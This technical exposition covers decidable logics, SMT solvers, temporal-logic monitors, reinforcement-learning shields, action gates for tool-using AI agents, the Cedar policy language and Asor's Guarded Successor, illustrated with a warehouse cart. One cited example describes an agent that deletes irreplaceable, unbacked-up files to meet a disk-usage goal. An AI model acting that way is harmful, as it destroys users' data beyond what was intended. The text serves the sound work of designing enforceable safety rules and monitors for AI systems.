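Some additions to these theories preserve decidability. Suppose the cart can dock every four minutes, and a rule requires at least three chances to dock between minute y and minute z. *Presburger arithmetic with threshold counting quantifiers is easy* (2021) shows that adding quantifiers such as "at least three values of x" to Presburger arithmetic still allows quantifier elimination in triply exponential time. That bound holds only if the number is fixed in advance. If the number is a variable, the paper's procedure still works, but the only time bound given is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the formula.

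Allowing formulas to multiply whole-number variables can make a theory undecidable. *618* (Coulter, 2015), a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, explains that multiplication makes it possible to code a finite list of numbers as a single number. For instance, 23 leaves the remainders 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, so together with those divisors it codes the list 2, 3, 2. A formula can then describe a machine's run as a list of states, much as in the proof of Trakhtenbrot's theorem, so an algorithm for deciding such formulas would solve the halting problem.

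Squaring alone is enough to cause this, because 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y². So the braking rule v² ≤ 2ad, which is harmless over the reals, falls outside Presburger arithmetic if the designers measure speed in whole units and let v vary.

The reals don't have the same problem. Any set of real numbers that a formula in Tarski's language defines is a finite union of intervals, counting single points as intervals. The whole numbers are not such a set, so no formula can define them and use them to code lists. If the designers add a predicate Whole(x) for "x is a whole number", the problem returns, because the language already includes multiplication. They can have the predicate if they give up multiplying variables by each other. Volker Weispfenning showed in 1999 how to eliminate quantifiers when real and whole-number variables occur together in linear formulas. Such formulas can express a rule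 about the number of crates and the metres of shelf they take up, provided every crate has a fixed width.

Formulas that use the sine function can define the whole numbers. The zeros of sine are the multiples of π, so a formula can define π as the smallest positive zero, and x is then a whole number exactly when sin(πx) = 0. The designers may run into this problem when they describe the cart's direction. They can avoid it by storing the direction as two numbers c and s with c² + s² = 1, instead of as an angle, because turning the cart then involves only sums and products.

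But adding a predicate for an infinite scattered set to the reals doesn't always make the theory undecidable. *Quantifier elimination for the reals with a predicate* shows that the reals with a predicate for the powers of two still allow quantifier elimination once divisibility predicates are added. The designers can therefore describe the cart's waiting times if it waits 1, 2, 4, 8 … seconds between attempts to enter a bay.

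Presburger arithmetic becomes undecidable if we add one predicate with no fixed meaning. Suppose time slots are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Reserved(n) means that slot n is reserved, without specifying which slots those are. A sentence is a theorem if it is true whichever slots are reserved. Joseph Halpern proved in 1991 that deciding which sentences are theorems is much harder than the halting problem.

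It is undecidable because its formulas can express multiplication. A formula can require that slots 0 and 1 are reserved, that every reserved slot has a later one after it, and that the gap between neighbouring reserved slots grows by 2 each time. Only the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 … fit this description, so x² is the reserved slot whose next neighbour comes 2x + 1 slots later. Multiplication can be defined from squaring and addition, so any statement A about adding and multiplying whole numbers can be written into the formula "if Reserved fits the description, then A", which is a theorem exactly when A is true. No program can list the true statements of that arithmetic, so no program can even list the theorems.

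The slow-down rule ∀t (Near(t) → Slow(t)) also contains free predicates over numbered steps. Temporal logic remains decidable because its formulas allow comparing moments but not adding them.

### Exponentials and Schanuel's conjecture

If the cart coasts and drag slows it in proportion to its speed, its speed after t seconds is ve^(−kt). Tarski asked whether the theory of the reals remains decidable when the language includes the exponential function, and nobody has answered the question without relying on an unproved assumption.

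Not all quantifiers can be eliminated here, but Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that every formula is equivalent to one whose only quantifiers are "there is" quantifiers at the front. The definable sets of numbers are still finite unions of intervals, so the exponential function, unlike sine, doesn't make the whole numbers definable. In the same year, Angus Macintyre and Wilkie gave a decision procedure that depends on Schanuel's conjecture. This conjecture is that if no number in a list of n numbers is a sum of rational multiples of the others, then at least n of the numbers and their exponentials are linked by no polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

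Karimov, Nieuwveld and colleagues explain the difficulty in *Algorithmic Applications of Schanuel's Conjecture*. Suppose a program must determine whether some polynomial in log 2, log 3 and log 5 equals zero. If the value isn't zero, computing enough decimals will show this. If it is zero, every decimal will be zero, and the program could keep computing them forever without settling the question. Schanuel's conjecture implies that such a value is zero only for a reason that a program can eventually find. If the conjecture is false, the decision procedure might run forever on some sentences, but it would never give a wrong answer. Decidability is equivalent to a weaker conjecture, roughly that a program can compute how close to zero such values can get without being zero.

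Recent work has simplified the conditional result, but it still depends on Schanuel's conjecture. Assuming the conjecture, Berarducci and Gallinaro prove that a short set of axioms yields the complete theory. The axioms describe an ordered field with a function that is its own derivative and equals 1 at 0, and they require every nonempty definable set with an upper bound to have a least upper bound. Decidability follows because a program can list these axioms. *Revisiting the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (D'Aquino and Eterović, November 2026) still assumes the conjecture.

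The designers don't have to wait for a proof. Since eˣ is at least 1 + x, the coasting speed is never more than v/(1 + kt), so it is at most w whenever v ≤ w(1 + kt). That condition can be written in Tarski's language. For v = 2, k = 1 and w = 1, it guarantees that the cart has slowed to w after 1 second, although the cart actually reaches that speed after about 0.69 seconds. The approximate rule is stricter than necessary, but a program can always decide it.

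### Combining theories in SMT solvers

Engineers usually give such questions to an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. Z3 and cvc5 are widely used. To check a rule, engineers search for values that break it. Suppose the cart brakes at a = 1 when a person is 2 metres away, and its speed limit is 2.5. They search for a v with 0 ≤ v ≤ 2.5 and v² > 4, and the solver might return v = 2.5, a speed at which the cart would hit the person.

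Rules often mix theories. Number the bays 1 and 2, and let load(x) be the weight in bay x. The only thing the solver knows about load is that equal inputs give equal outputs. Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published a method in 1979 that gives each theory its own solver and lets the solvers exchange equations between shared variables. Take the constraints

x ≤ y, y ≤ x, load(x) ≠ load(y).

The arithmetic solver receives only the first two and the function solver only the third, and each part is satisfiable on its own. But the arithmetic solver derives x = y and passes it to the function solver, which then finds the contradiction.

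Sometimes the arithmetic solver can derive only a choice between equations, as when 1 ≤ x ≤ 2 gives x = 1 or x = 2. If the other constraints are load(x) ≠ load(1) and load(x) ≠ load(2), the combined solver has to try both cases before reporting a contradiction. A separate component handles these case splits, along with every "and" and "or" in the formula.

The original method requires that the theories share no symbols except the equality sign, and that any quantifier-free formula satisfiable in one of them is also satisfiable in an infinite structure. The bay axioms fail the second requirement because they allow exactly two objects. If another theory requires a third object, both solvers could report success even though no structure satisfies all the constraints together. Many-sorted logic, which Avigad describes as a variant of first-order logic whose variables range over different domains,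 can avoid this problem. It lets the designers limit the number of bays to two without limiting the number of distances.

Giving up quantifiers limits what designers can ask. A solver can search for one set of values that breaks a rule, but it can't check "for every load there is a braking rate that works at every speed" this way. Designers can sometimes eliminate the quantifiers beforehand, as with v² ≤ 2ad, but mixed theories may have no elimination procedure. Presburger arithmetic with the Reserved predicate is decidable without quantifiers by the method of Nelson and Oppen, but undecidable with them by Halpern's theorem. Many solvers still accept quantified formulas and try selected values for the variables, though they may return "unknown" or never finish.

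The table lists what the cart's rules might mention and which theory can express each item. Rules about when things happen also need temporal operators. Rules about other rules can use atomless Boolean algebras, which are algebras of "and", "or" and "not" in which every nonzero element has another nonzero element strictly below it.

| What the rule must mention | Example | Theory that can state it | Decidable? |
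|---|---|---|---|
| Measured quantities, added and compared | The gap to the wall exceeds the cart's length by 2 metres | Reals with addition and order | Yes |
| Products of measured quantities | v² ≤ 2ad | Ordered field of the reals | Yes |
| Counts, added and compared | The cart carries crates in pairs | Presburger arithmetic | Yes |
| "At least c" values, for a fixed c | Three chances to dock before minute z | Presburger arithmetic with threshold counting | Yes |
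| Counts and measured quantities together, without products of variables | Ten crates of fixed width fit on the shelf | Linear arithmetic over reals and whole numbers | Yes |
| Values that double | Waits of 1, 2, 4, 8 … seconds | Real field with a predicate for powers of two | Yes |
| Products of counts | Rows times columns of crates | Whole numbers with addition and multiplication | No |
| Exponential decay | Coasting against drag | Real field with the exponential function | Unknown; yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds |
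| Angles of any size | The cart's total rotation | Real field with the sine function | No |
| An unspecified set of numbers, with addition | Gaps between reserved slots | Presburger arithmetic with a free predicate | Only without quantifiers |

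## Writing rules about behaviour over time

A condition such as v² ≤ 2ad describes a single moment, but many prohibitions concern what a system does next and what it leaves behind. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early attempt to write such prohibitions for a software agent. Its title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one example, a user tells an agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent deletes irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

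### Forbidding new damage

Weld and Etzioni's main tool is a constraint written dont-disturb(C). If an instance of C is true at the start, no action in the plan may make it false. If C is "file f is on the backup tape or still exists", the agent may delete a file only after copying it to tape.

The agent's planner tests every effect of an action against every constraint before adding the action to a plan. If an effect would break a constraint, the planner can still use the action if that effect was already true at the start. If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can make that condition false. It can also make another part of the constraint true. Otherwise it has to drop the action and look for another plan. If deleting the file paper.tex would break the constraint, the planner can only archive the file first or drop the deletion, because the file exists and the deletion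 is unconditional.

These tests take little computation, and the constraints can't conflict with each other, because an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. A user's order doesn't override them. To make the agent tidy up after itself, Weld and Etzioni add a weaker constraint, restore(C), which the agent only has to satisfy by the end of the plan and which a direct order overrides.

The approach assumes that the agent knows the whole initial state, that its actions have fully predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. These assumptions fail in a warehouse, where a person can walk up to a speeding cart and make "near → slow" false without any action by the cart. Weld and Etzioni considered having the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action was harmless, but rejected this as computationally intractable.

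### Turning a temporal formula into a monitor

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli proposed for verifying programs in 1977, is less expressive than a general temporal logic because its formulas have no variables for objects. The cart's rules have already used three of its four main operators: G ("at every moment from now on"), X ("at the next step") and F ("at some moment, now or later"). The fourth is U ("until"). The formula p U q means that q holds now or at some later step, and that p holds at every step before that.

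For example, "outside U free" requires the cart to stay outside until the bay is free, and also requires the bay to become free eventually.

The rule "whenever a person is near, the cart is slow at the next step" is G(near → X slow). A monitor for it only has to store whether a person was near at the previous step, so it can be a small automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads the run. It starts in the state "free".

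| State | What holds at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| free | nobody is near | free |
| free | a person is near | must be slow |
| must be slow | the cart is slow and nobody is near | free |
| must be slow | the cart is slow and a person is near | must be slow |
| must be slow | the cart is not slow | violation |

The automaton can also prevent violations if it runs before each command takes effect. Suppose a person is near at step 3 and the controller issues the command "fast" for step 4. The automaton is then in the state "must be slow", so a gate can replace the command with "slow", and the run never reaches "violation".

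The same construction works for every safety property that linear temporal logic can express. Cimatti and colleagues recall a theorem that every such property is equivalent to a formula Gα, where α refers only to the present and the past. In the example, α is "if a person was near at the previous step, the cart is slow now". A finite automaton can track whether any such α holds at each step.

### The cost of checking and of synthesis

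Designers can check three things about a temporal formula. Satisfiability checking determines whether any run makes the formula true, which shows designers whether their rules conflict. Model checking determines whether every run of a given finite system makes it true. Synthesis determines whether some controller can make it true whatever its environment does, and constructs one if so.

A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that satisfiability and model checking are both PSPACE-complete, which places them among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The standard model-checking method takes time exponential in the formula's length but proportional to the system's number of states. Rules are usually short, so the number of states is the main difficulty in practice.

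Synthesis is harder, and Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. It can also fail for rules that don't conflict. If the designers add GF ¬slow, which requires the cart to go fast infinitely often, the cart can satisfy both this and the slow-down rule when nobody ever comes near it. But no controller can guarantee both, because a person could stay near the cart forever.

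### Shields for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its policy, its way of choosing actions, to collect more reward. It may break rules while it learns, and the finished policy is not guaranteed to obey them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addressed this with a shield, a component that designers compute in advance to block unsafe actions during and after learning.

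The gate in the previous example checks only one step ahead, which isn't enough if the cart needs more than one step to slow down. Suppose the cart has three speeds, slow, medium and fast, and can drop only one level per step. If a person appears while it is going fast, it can only slow to medium by the next step, so no command can prevent the violation. A shield therefore has to stop the cart from reaching the fast speed anywhere a person could appear.

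The method of Alshiekh and colleagues finds such situations by treating the problem as a game between the system and its surroundings. Each position combines a state of the rule's automaton with a state of an abstraction, a coarse description of what the surroundings can do. The method first removes the positions where the rule is already broken. It then removes any position where the surroundings can make a move after which every action available to the system leads to a removed position, and repeats this until no such positions remain. The shield allows exactly the actions that lead to the remaining positions.

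The paper's example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Inflow is at most 2 litres per second, outflow may be zero, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 positions. The shield blocks the learner from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because up to 6 more litres could flow in before the valve may close again.

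Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the rule and block an action only if, under the abstraction, it could lead to a violation that the shield could no longer prevent. A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe choice. A shield that replaces choices has to stay on after training, since the learner may not have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

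The shield's guarantee holds only as long as the surroundings behave as the abstraction allows. If they do something it rules out, that counts as a win for the system in the game, so the shield guarantees nothing from then on. For example, if the abstraction rules out people in a fenced aisle, the shield lets the cart go fast there, even when someone has left the gate open.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a Python tool for building shields. It also notes that researchers have built shields from temporal logic combined with theories such as arithmetic. That combination would allow a temporal rule to include v² ≤ 2ad.

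Shielding is harder when designers accept a small probability of a violation, which they may want to do because avoiding every possible violation may rule out most actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can then both guarantee the limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. Suppose chance sends the cart to bay a or bay b with equal probability, each bay has a shortcut that always breaks a rule, and the designers accept a 50% chance of a violation. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the bays is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both always breaks a rule. When the cart is in bay a, the shield has no record of what the policy would have done in bay b. A shield that allows both shortcuts therefore permits the policy that always breaks a rule, while blocking either shortcut interferes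 with an acceptable policy.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that settle such choices in advance, for instance by allowing the shortcut only in bay a. These shields stay within the limit and become more permissive as they process more logged histories, though they may need very many histories.

Designers also rarely know the exact probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives a shield that needs only a range of possible probabilities and guarantees the limit in the worst case. The paper also proves that the shield allows every safe policy. This theorem and the impossibility result can both be true only if they rest on different definitions of a shield. The impossibility result covers shields whose only inputs are the history of one run and the policy's current choice.

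### Learning from temporal goals

Designers can also use a temporal formula as the goal of learning, instead of a hand-written reward. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) reports that most methods pair each state of the environment with a state of an automaton built from the formula. For the slow-down rule, the learner then receives the cart's position and speed together with "free" or "must be slow", so it doesn't need to remember the past. *SpecRLBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for how well learned policies generalise, notes that these methods typically assume that a labelling function is available to determine which atomic propositions hold in each state.

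The main obstacle is that for most temporal goals, no amount of experience fixed in advance is enough to reliably learn a nearly optimal policy. The usual guarantee in learning theory, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), requires a learner to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of trials that depends only on the desired accuracy and confidence and on the numbers of states and actions. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that a learner can have this guarantee for a temporal goal exactly when some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies the goal.

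The argument uses two environments that look alike. The agent starts in a state g and has two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal h with a tiny probability p, and the second leads to a dead end q with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the other environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Always choosing the right action reaches h with certainty in the long run, but the agent can't tell which action is right until it has left g. The probability that it leaves g within N tries is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, the agent has about a 0.1% chance of leaving g in a thousand tries. For any N, a small enough p makes the tries almost useless for telling the environments apart.

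The goal "never reach q" fails in the same two environments, so the result also applies to safety properties, including the slow-down rule. A deadline removes the problem, because if the agent only has to avoid q for the next hundred steps and p is tiny, either action is almost certain to succeed.

If a goal has no deadline, the learner needs some information about the environment, such as the smallest probability of any transition. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) shows that the learner needs only one number, which measures how quickly the goal can be achieved in the environment. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) points out that such numbers are usually unknown, and instead gives an algorithm whose policies become optimal in the limit for goals of the form "eventually reach h". Any such algorithm can be turned into one for all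 of linear temporal logic. Yang and colleagues' theorem implies that nobody can compute in advance how long learning will take in an arbitrary environment.

A shield avoids this problem because the designers supply the abstraction. If they know which action can lead to q, the shield can block that action before the agent has tried anything.

### Gates for agents that use tools

AI agents built on language models send emails, move money and edit files, and their actions carry data such as a recipient and an amount. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) asks which policies, meaning sets of permitted runs, a gate can enforce on such an agent if the gate must decide on each action before the action takes effect. The gate can use a fixed list of yes-or-no predicates, such as "this recipient is approved". In this part of the work, Ray assumes that the predicates are always correct, and treats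 fallible judges separately.

A satisfactory gate never lets a violation through and never alters a run that obeys the policy. Ray proves that such a gate exists exactly when the policy permits at least one run, is a safety property, and has good prefixes that the gate's kind of machine can recognise. A good prefix is a finite beginning of a run that doesn't yet contain a violation. Under these conditions, the gate blocks any action that would turn a good prefix into a bad one.

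The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" shows why a policy enforced by Ray's gate has to be a safety property. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must allow it, because a confirmation may follow. If none ever comes, the money has already gone. A mechanism that held the payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the policy, but the gate can't delay an action and release it later. Designers can instead require the confirmation before the payment, which is a safety property.

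Enforcing a policy can be easy even when analysing it is impossible. Ray shows that if policies have two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero, it is undecidable whether a policy ever forbids anything. The proof uses Minsky machines, which are programs whose only memory is two such counters. No algorithm can determine, for every Minsky machine, whether it halts. Ray writes a policy that carries out one instruction of the machine each time the agent performs an action called "tick", and forbids the tick that would make the machine halt. The policy therefore forbids something exactly when the machine halts. A gate could still enforce this policy, since the gate only has to carry out one instruction per tick.

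Spending caps avoid this because their counters never go down. If the cap is 500 for each recipient, a total of 501 can stand for every higher total, since none of them can return below the cap. Recipients' totals are also independent, so if a run exceeds one recipient's cap, the payments to that recipient alone form a run that exceeds it too. A checker therefore needs to consider only one recipient and finitely many totals. Revocation ("after the user revokes access, send nothing") is simpler still, because it needs only a yes-or-no flag. Ray proves that deciding whether such policies ever forbid anything is in PSPACE.

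A daily cap also fits if the policy starts a new total for each recipient each day instead of resetting the old one, although the cap then depends on a trusted clock. But the rules may compare totals only with fixed numbers, not with each other. Otherwise, one total could count additions and another subtractions, and their difference would behave like a counter that can go down.

The cart's designers could run into the same limit. The numbers of crates in bays a and b go up and down, and a rule might depend on whether a bay is empty. Such rules can encode a Minsky machine if the bays can hold any number of crates. If each bay holds at most 40, there are only 41 × 41 = 1,681 combinations, and a program can check them all.

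### A policy language in production use

Amazon Web Services uses Cedar, a decidable policy language, at scale to control who may do what in its products. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe its design in *Cedar*. Each policy permits or forbids some actions by some users on some resources. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. The language has no general loops, so every decision terminates.

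A compiler translates Cedar policies into formulas for an SMT solver, using only decidable theories. The compiler writes out finitely many conditions about particular objects where an ordinary translation would need "for all", for example to require that no group contains itself. On the example policies, translating and answering a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average.

The solver can check whether rewriting a set of policies has changed its meaning. It searches for a request that one version allows and the other denies. Cutler and colleagues start with a to-do application in which any user may create lists and view their own, except that interns may not create lists. Someone then merges these two policies into one. The solver finds that Aaron, an intern, could view his lists under the old policies but can't under the new one, because the merged policy applies the exception to both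 actions.

A policy can also fail while it runs, for instance by referring to an attribute that doesn't exist. Cedar then ignores the policy, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). This is dangerous if the policy was a prohibition, so Cedar includes a validator that looks for such errors beforehand. Cutler and colleagues proved in Lean that their design has the properties they wanted, including the validator's guarantees.

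Cedar's formulas are simpler than temporal ones because each decision depends only on the current request, the stored data and the policies. To enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access", the application must record the revocation in its data. Cedar can check that the policies deny every request once that record exists, but not that the application always creates it.

### Objects that come and go

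Linear temporal logic needs a fixed list of atomic propositions. That works for two bays, but a warehouse may handle an unlimited number of crates over the years, and each would need its own propositions. The situation calculus is a logical language that can describe such domains. In it, At(x, l, s) means that object x is at location l in situation s, and do(m, s) is the situation that results from performing action m in s. Axioms specify when each action is possible and what is true afterwards.

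Few questions about such descriptions are decidable in general. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi (2015), in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, found a large class for which checking temporal properties is decidable. In this class, the number of facts true at any one time, such as which item is where, never exceeds a fixed bound, but the total number of objects can be infinite. One of their examples is a robot in a warehouse with k storage places and a shipping dock. Each place holds at most one item, and a new item can arrive only when the dock is empty. The warehouse therefore never holds more than k + 1 items at once, though infinitely many may pass through over time.

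The proof merges situations that differ only in which objects play which roles. If crate 17 is at the dock in one situation and crate 4,012 is there in another, and everything else matches, the same actions are possible in both and lead to matching results. If the number of facts is bounded, only finitely many situations remain after merging, and they satisfy the same formulas as the original infinite system. A program can then check, for example, whether every crate that arrives eventually leaves. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time.

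If a description has no bound, designers can impose one by making any action that would exceed it impossible. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a phone that cannot take another photo when its memory is full. Imposing a bound changes what the system can do, and the system may get stuck unless some action removes objects. A program can check whether a description already stays within a bound, so designers can avoid imposing one unnecessarily.

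## Writing rules about other rules: Guarded Successor

Cedar's solver can compare an old set of policies with a new one, but from outside the policy language. Suppose the cart receives new rules by radio while it is running, and the designers want it to refuse any that would let it speed past people. They need a rule about other rules. *Guarded Successor* (Asor, 2024) proposes a decidable temporal logic for writing such rules. The running program, the update and the safety conditions are all sentences of one language, so the program can reject an update that doesn't meet the conditions. Asor's company, IDNI, is turning the logic into a programming language called Tau.

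### Rules as elements of an algebra

Asor starts by treating rules as objects, much as arithmetic treats numbers. In linear temporal logic, two rules count as the same object if exactly the same runs satisfy them, so G(near → slow) and ¬F(near ∧ ¬slow) are one object. For rules x and y, x ∩ y means "x and y", x ∪ y means "x or y", and x′ means "not x". The symbol 0 stands for a contradictory rule, which no run satisfies, and 1 stands for a rule that every run satisfies.

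These objects form a Boolean algebra, because ∩, ∪ and ′ obey the same laws as the intersection, union and complement of sets. Logicians call it the Lindenbaum–Tarski algebra of the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mathematics of Boolean Algebra* describes the same construction for first-order theories, where two sentences represent the same element if the theory proves them equivalent.

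In such an algebra, x ≤ y means x ∩ y′ = 0. That is, no run satisfies x while violating y, so x implies y. If s is the slow-down rule G(near → slow) and u is the proposed rule G slow, then u ≤ s. We can therefore check whether an update u satisfies a safety condition s by checking a single equation, u ∩ s′ = 0.

An atom is a nonzero element with nothing strictly between it and 0. For rules, an atom is a consistent rule that becomes inconsistent if made any stronger. Suppose the language describes only one moment and has only the propositions "near" and "slow". There are then four possible situations and 2⁴ = 16 inequivalent rules. The rule "near ∧ slow" is an atom because it settles everything the language can express.

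With infinitely many propositions, there are no atoms. Any consistent rule A is a finite text, so some proposition p doesn't occur in it. Both A ∧ p and A ∧ ¬p are then consistent, so A ∧ p is strictly stronger than A.

Asor states this result for every logic with an infinite vocabulary, which is slightly too general, because the unused symbol must be free to vary. If a first-order language has infinitely many constants but no relation symbols except equality, the sentence "there is exactly one object" is an atom. All the constants must name that object, so the sentence settles every other sentence in the language. This exception doesn't affect Asor's own construction, whose constants range over an infinite algebra.

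A finite vocabulary can produce atoms even in a language with infinitely many inequivalent sentences. Jeřábek (2026) recalls in *Boolean algebras* that the theory of atomless Boolean algebras with more than one element is complete. Every other sentence in the plain language of Boolean algebras therefore either follows from or contradicts the sentence "this algebra is atomless and has more than one element", which makes that sentence an atom.

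The same theorem shows that all countable atomless algebras with more than one element are isomorphic. Any ordinary language has countably many sentences, since each is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet. So if the sentences of two quite different logics both form atomless algebras, those algebras are isomorphic, and one decision method can work for both.

### Referring to sentences without their syntax

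Asor first builds a language without time, called NSO ("nullary second order"). Its variables range over the elements of an atomless algebra, and each rule of the base language becomes a constant, written in curly brackets. For example,

∀x (x ≤ {G slow} → x ≤ {G(near → slow)})

means that every rule at least as strong as "always slow" implies the slow-down rule.

So far NSO refers only to the base language's rules. Each of its own sentences is either true or false, because the algebra they describe is fixed, so they form an algebra containing only 0 and 1. Asor therefore adds infinitely many uninterpreted constants, which makes the algebra of NSO's sentences atomless too. For example, if c is one of these constants, the sentence c = 0 is neither a theorem nor a contradiction. NSO sentences can then appear in brackets inside other NSO sentences, and a program decides a sentence by working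 outwards from the innermost brackets. NSO is decidable whenever its base language is.

A language that refers to its own sentences seems to conflict with Tarski's undefinability theorem. The theorem concerns languages that can describe their own syntax, usually by giving every formula a code number. Suppose such a language had a formula True(n) that held exactly for the codes of true sentences. Then it could express D(n), "inserting the number n into the formula with code n produces a sentence that is not true". If d is the code of D, inserting d into D produces the sentence D(d), so D(d) is true exactly when it is not true. This is a contradiction, so no such formula True can exist.

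The proof depends on finding a formula from its code and inserting a number into it. NSO can't express either operation. It can combine sentences with ∩, ∪ and ′ and compare the results, but it can't refer to how a sentence is written, and equivalent sentences are the same element. The sentence D(d) therefore can't be constructed.

NSO has no truth predicate either. If A is an NSO sentence, then {A} = 1 means that A holds whatever the uninterpreted constants stand for, which is stronger than A being true. So if a dispatcher sends the cart arbitrary sentences, designers can't require the cart to act on a message "if the message is true". They could instead keep a sentence k that records the information the cart has, and require the cart to act on a message m if k ≤ m, meaning that k implies m.

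### Eliminating a quantifier over rules

The decision method eliminates quantifiers. Any equation can take the form f(x) = 0, and two equations f(x) = 0 and h(x) = 0 combine into f(x) ∪ h(x) = 0. Conditions of the form g(x) ≠ 0 don't combine in this way, so the general task is to eliminate x from

∃x (f(x) = 0 ∧ g₁(x) ≠ 0 ∧ … ∧ gₘ(x) ≠ 0).

Let f(0) and f(1) be the results of putting 0 and 1 in place of x. Asor proves that, in an atomless algebra, a suitable x exists exactly when

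f(0) ∩ f(1) = 0

and, for every i from 1 to m,

(f(1)′ ∩ gᵢ(1)) ∪ (f(0)′ ∩ gᵢ(0)) ≠ 0.

We can picture the elements as regions. The equation f(x) = 0 requires x to cover all of f(0) and stay out of f(1), which is possible only if those two regions don't overlap. A solution x can cover any place outside f(1), which gives gᵢ the value gᵢ(1) there. It can leave any place outside f(0) uncovered, which gives gᵢ the value gᵢ(0) there. The second line requires at least one of these options to make gᵢ nonzero somewhere.

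One condition may require x to cover some of a nonzero element while another requires x to leave some of it uncovered. In an atomless algebra, the element can always be split so that x meets both conditions. In the algebra containing only 0 and 1, the element 1 can't be split, so x ≠ 0 and x′ ≠ 0 can each be satisfied, but not by the same x.

To see the rule at work, ask whether a rule y has a consistent rule strictly stronger than it, which is the formula ∃x (0 < x < y). Its parts are

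x ∩ y′ = 0, x ≠ 0, y ∩ x′ ≠ 0.

Here f(x) = x ∩ y′, so f(0) = 0 and f(1) = y′, and their intersection is 0 as required. For g₁(x) = x, the second line gives (y ∩ 1) ∪ (1 ∩ 0), which is y. For g₂(x) = y ∩ x′, it gives (y ∩ 0) ∪ (1 ∩ y), which is also y. The whole formula therefore reduces to

y ≠ 0.

Every consistent rule can be strengthened without contradiction, as one would expect in an atomless algebra.

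### For every input an output, forever

Guarded Successor adds time to this language. A specification relates the current inputs and outputs to those of a fixed number of earlier steps. The inputs and outputs can themselves be sentences. A program must be able to follow the specification without knowing future inputs, so at every step, whatever the input, there must be an output that satisfies the specification and lets the program continue forever.

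A requirement can depend on future inputs, as in "each output equals the next input". Every infinite sequence of inputs has a sequence of outputs that meets this requirement, but no program can produce it, because each output depends on an input that has not yet arrived. Asor excludes such cases by ordering the quantifiers as ∀x₁ ∃y₁ ∀x₂ ∃y₂ …, so the program must choose each output y before it receives the next input x.

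No program can evaluate an infinite string of quantifiers directly, so Asor builds it in stages. Let φ₀ be the specification for the current step. Let φₙ₊₁ mean that φ₀ holds now and that, for every next input, there is a next output after which φₙ holds. Then φₙ means that the run can continue for n more steps, whatever the inputs. Each formula implies the one before it.

The elimination rule removes the new quantifiers at every stage, so each formula φₙ is equivalent to a quantifier-free formula with the same few variables and constants. There are only finitely many such formulas up to equivalence, so the sequence can't keep getting stronger. At some stage φₙ₊₁ is equivalent to φₙ, and nothing changes after that. This final formula is called φ∞. If φ∞ holds now, then every next input has an output after which φ∞ holds again, so the run never gets stuck. To decide whether the specification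 is workable, a program computes φ∞ and checks that a run can start in a way that satisfies it.

A program can also use the formula φ∞ to run the specification. At each step, the program inserts the current input and the recorded earlier values, then solves for an output. A requirement that something happen at least once needs an extra output that records whether it has happened.

Take the specification "each new rule is strictly stronger than the last and never contradictory", or

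0 < y(n) < y(n−1).

There are no inputs, so φ₁ only adds the condition that some z satisfies 0 < z < y(n). By the elimination above, this is equivalent to y(n) ≠ 0, which the specification already requires. So φ₁ is equivalent to φ₀, and the sequence stops after one stage. A run can start from y(0) = 1, the rule that permits everything, and continue forever.

This specification fails in any finite algebra, because each strict strengthening excludes at least one atom and there are only finitely many. With only "near" and "slow" at one moment, there are four possible situations. The designers could begin with 1, which permits all four, then require near → slow, which permits three, then slow, which permits two, then near ∧ slow, which permits one. The next rule would have to permit none.

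If y is a whole number, by contrast, the condition for continuing n more steps is y > n, so each stage is strictly stronger than the last and the sequence never settles. A countdown can last for any finite number of steps if it starts high enough, so checking longer and longer finite runs would never reveal that no countdown lasts forever.

### The triple-exponential bound

For n variables and k constants, Asor gives the bound

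2^(2^(k·2ⁿ))

on the number of inequivalent formulas. (Since formulas can combine constants into new ones, k is best read as the number of separate pieces into which the constants divide the algebra.) The example has two variables and no constants except 0 and 1, so k = 1 and the bound is 65,536. A specification with one input stream and one output stream that refers back one step has four variables. The bound is then a number with 19,729 digits.

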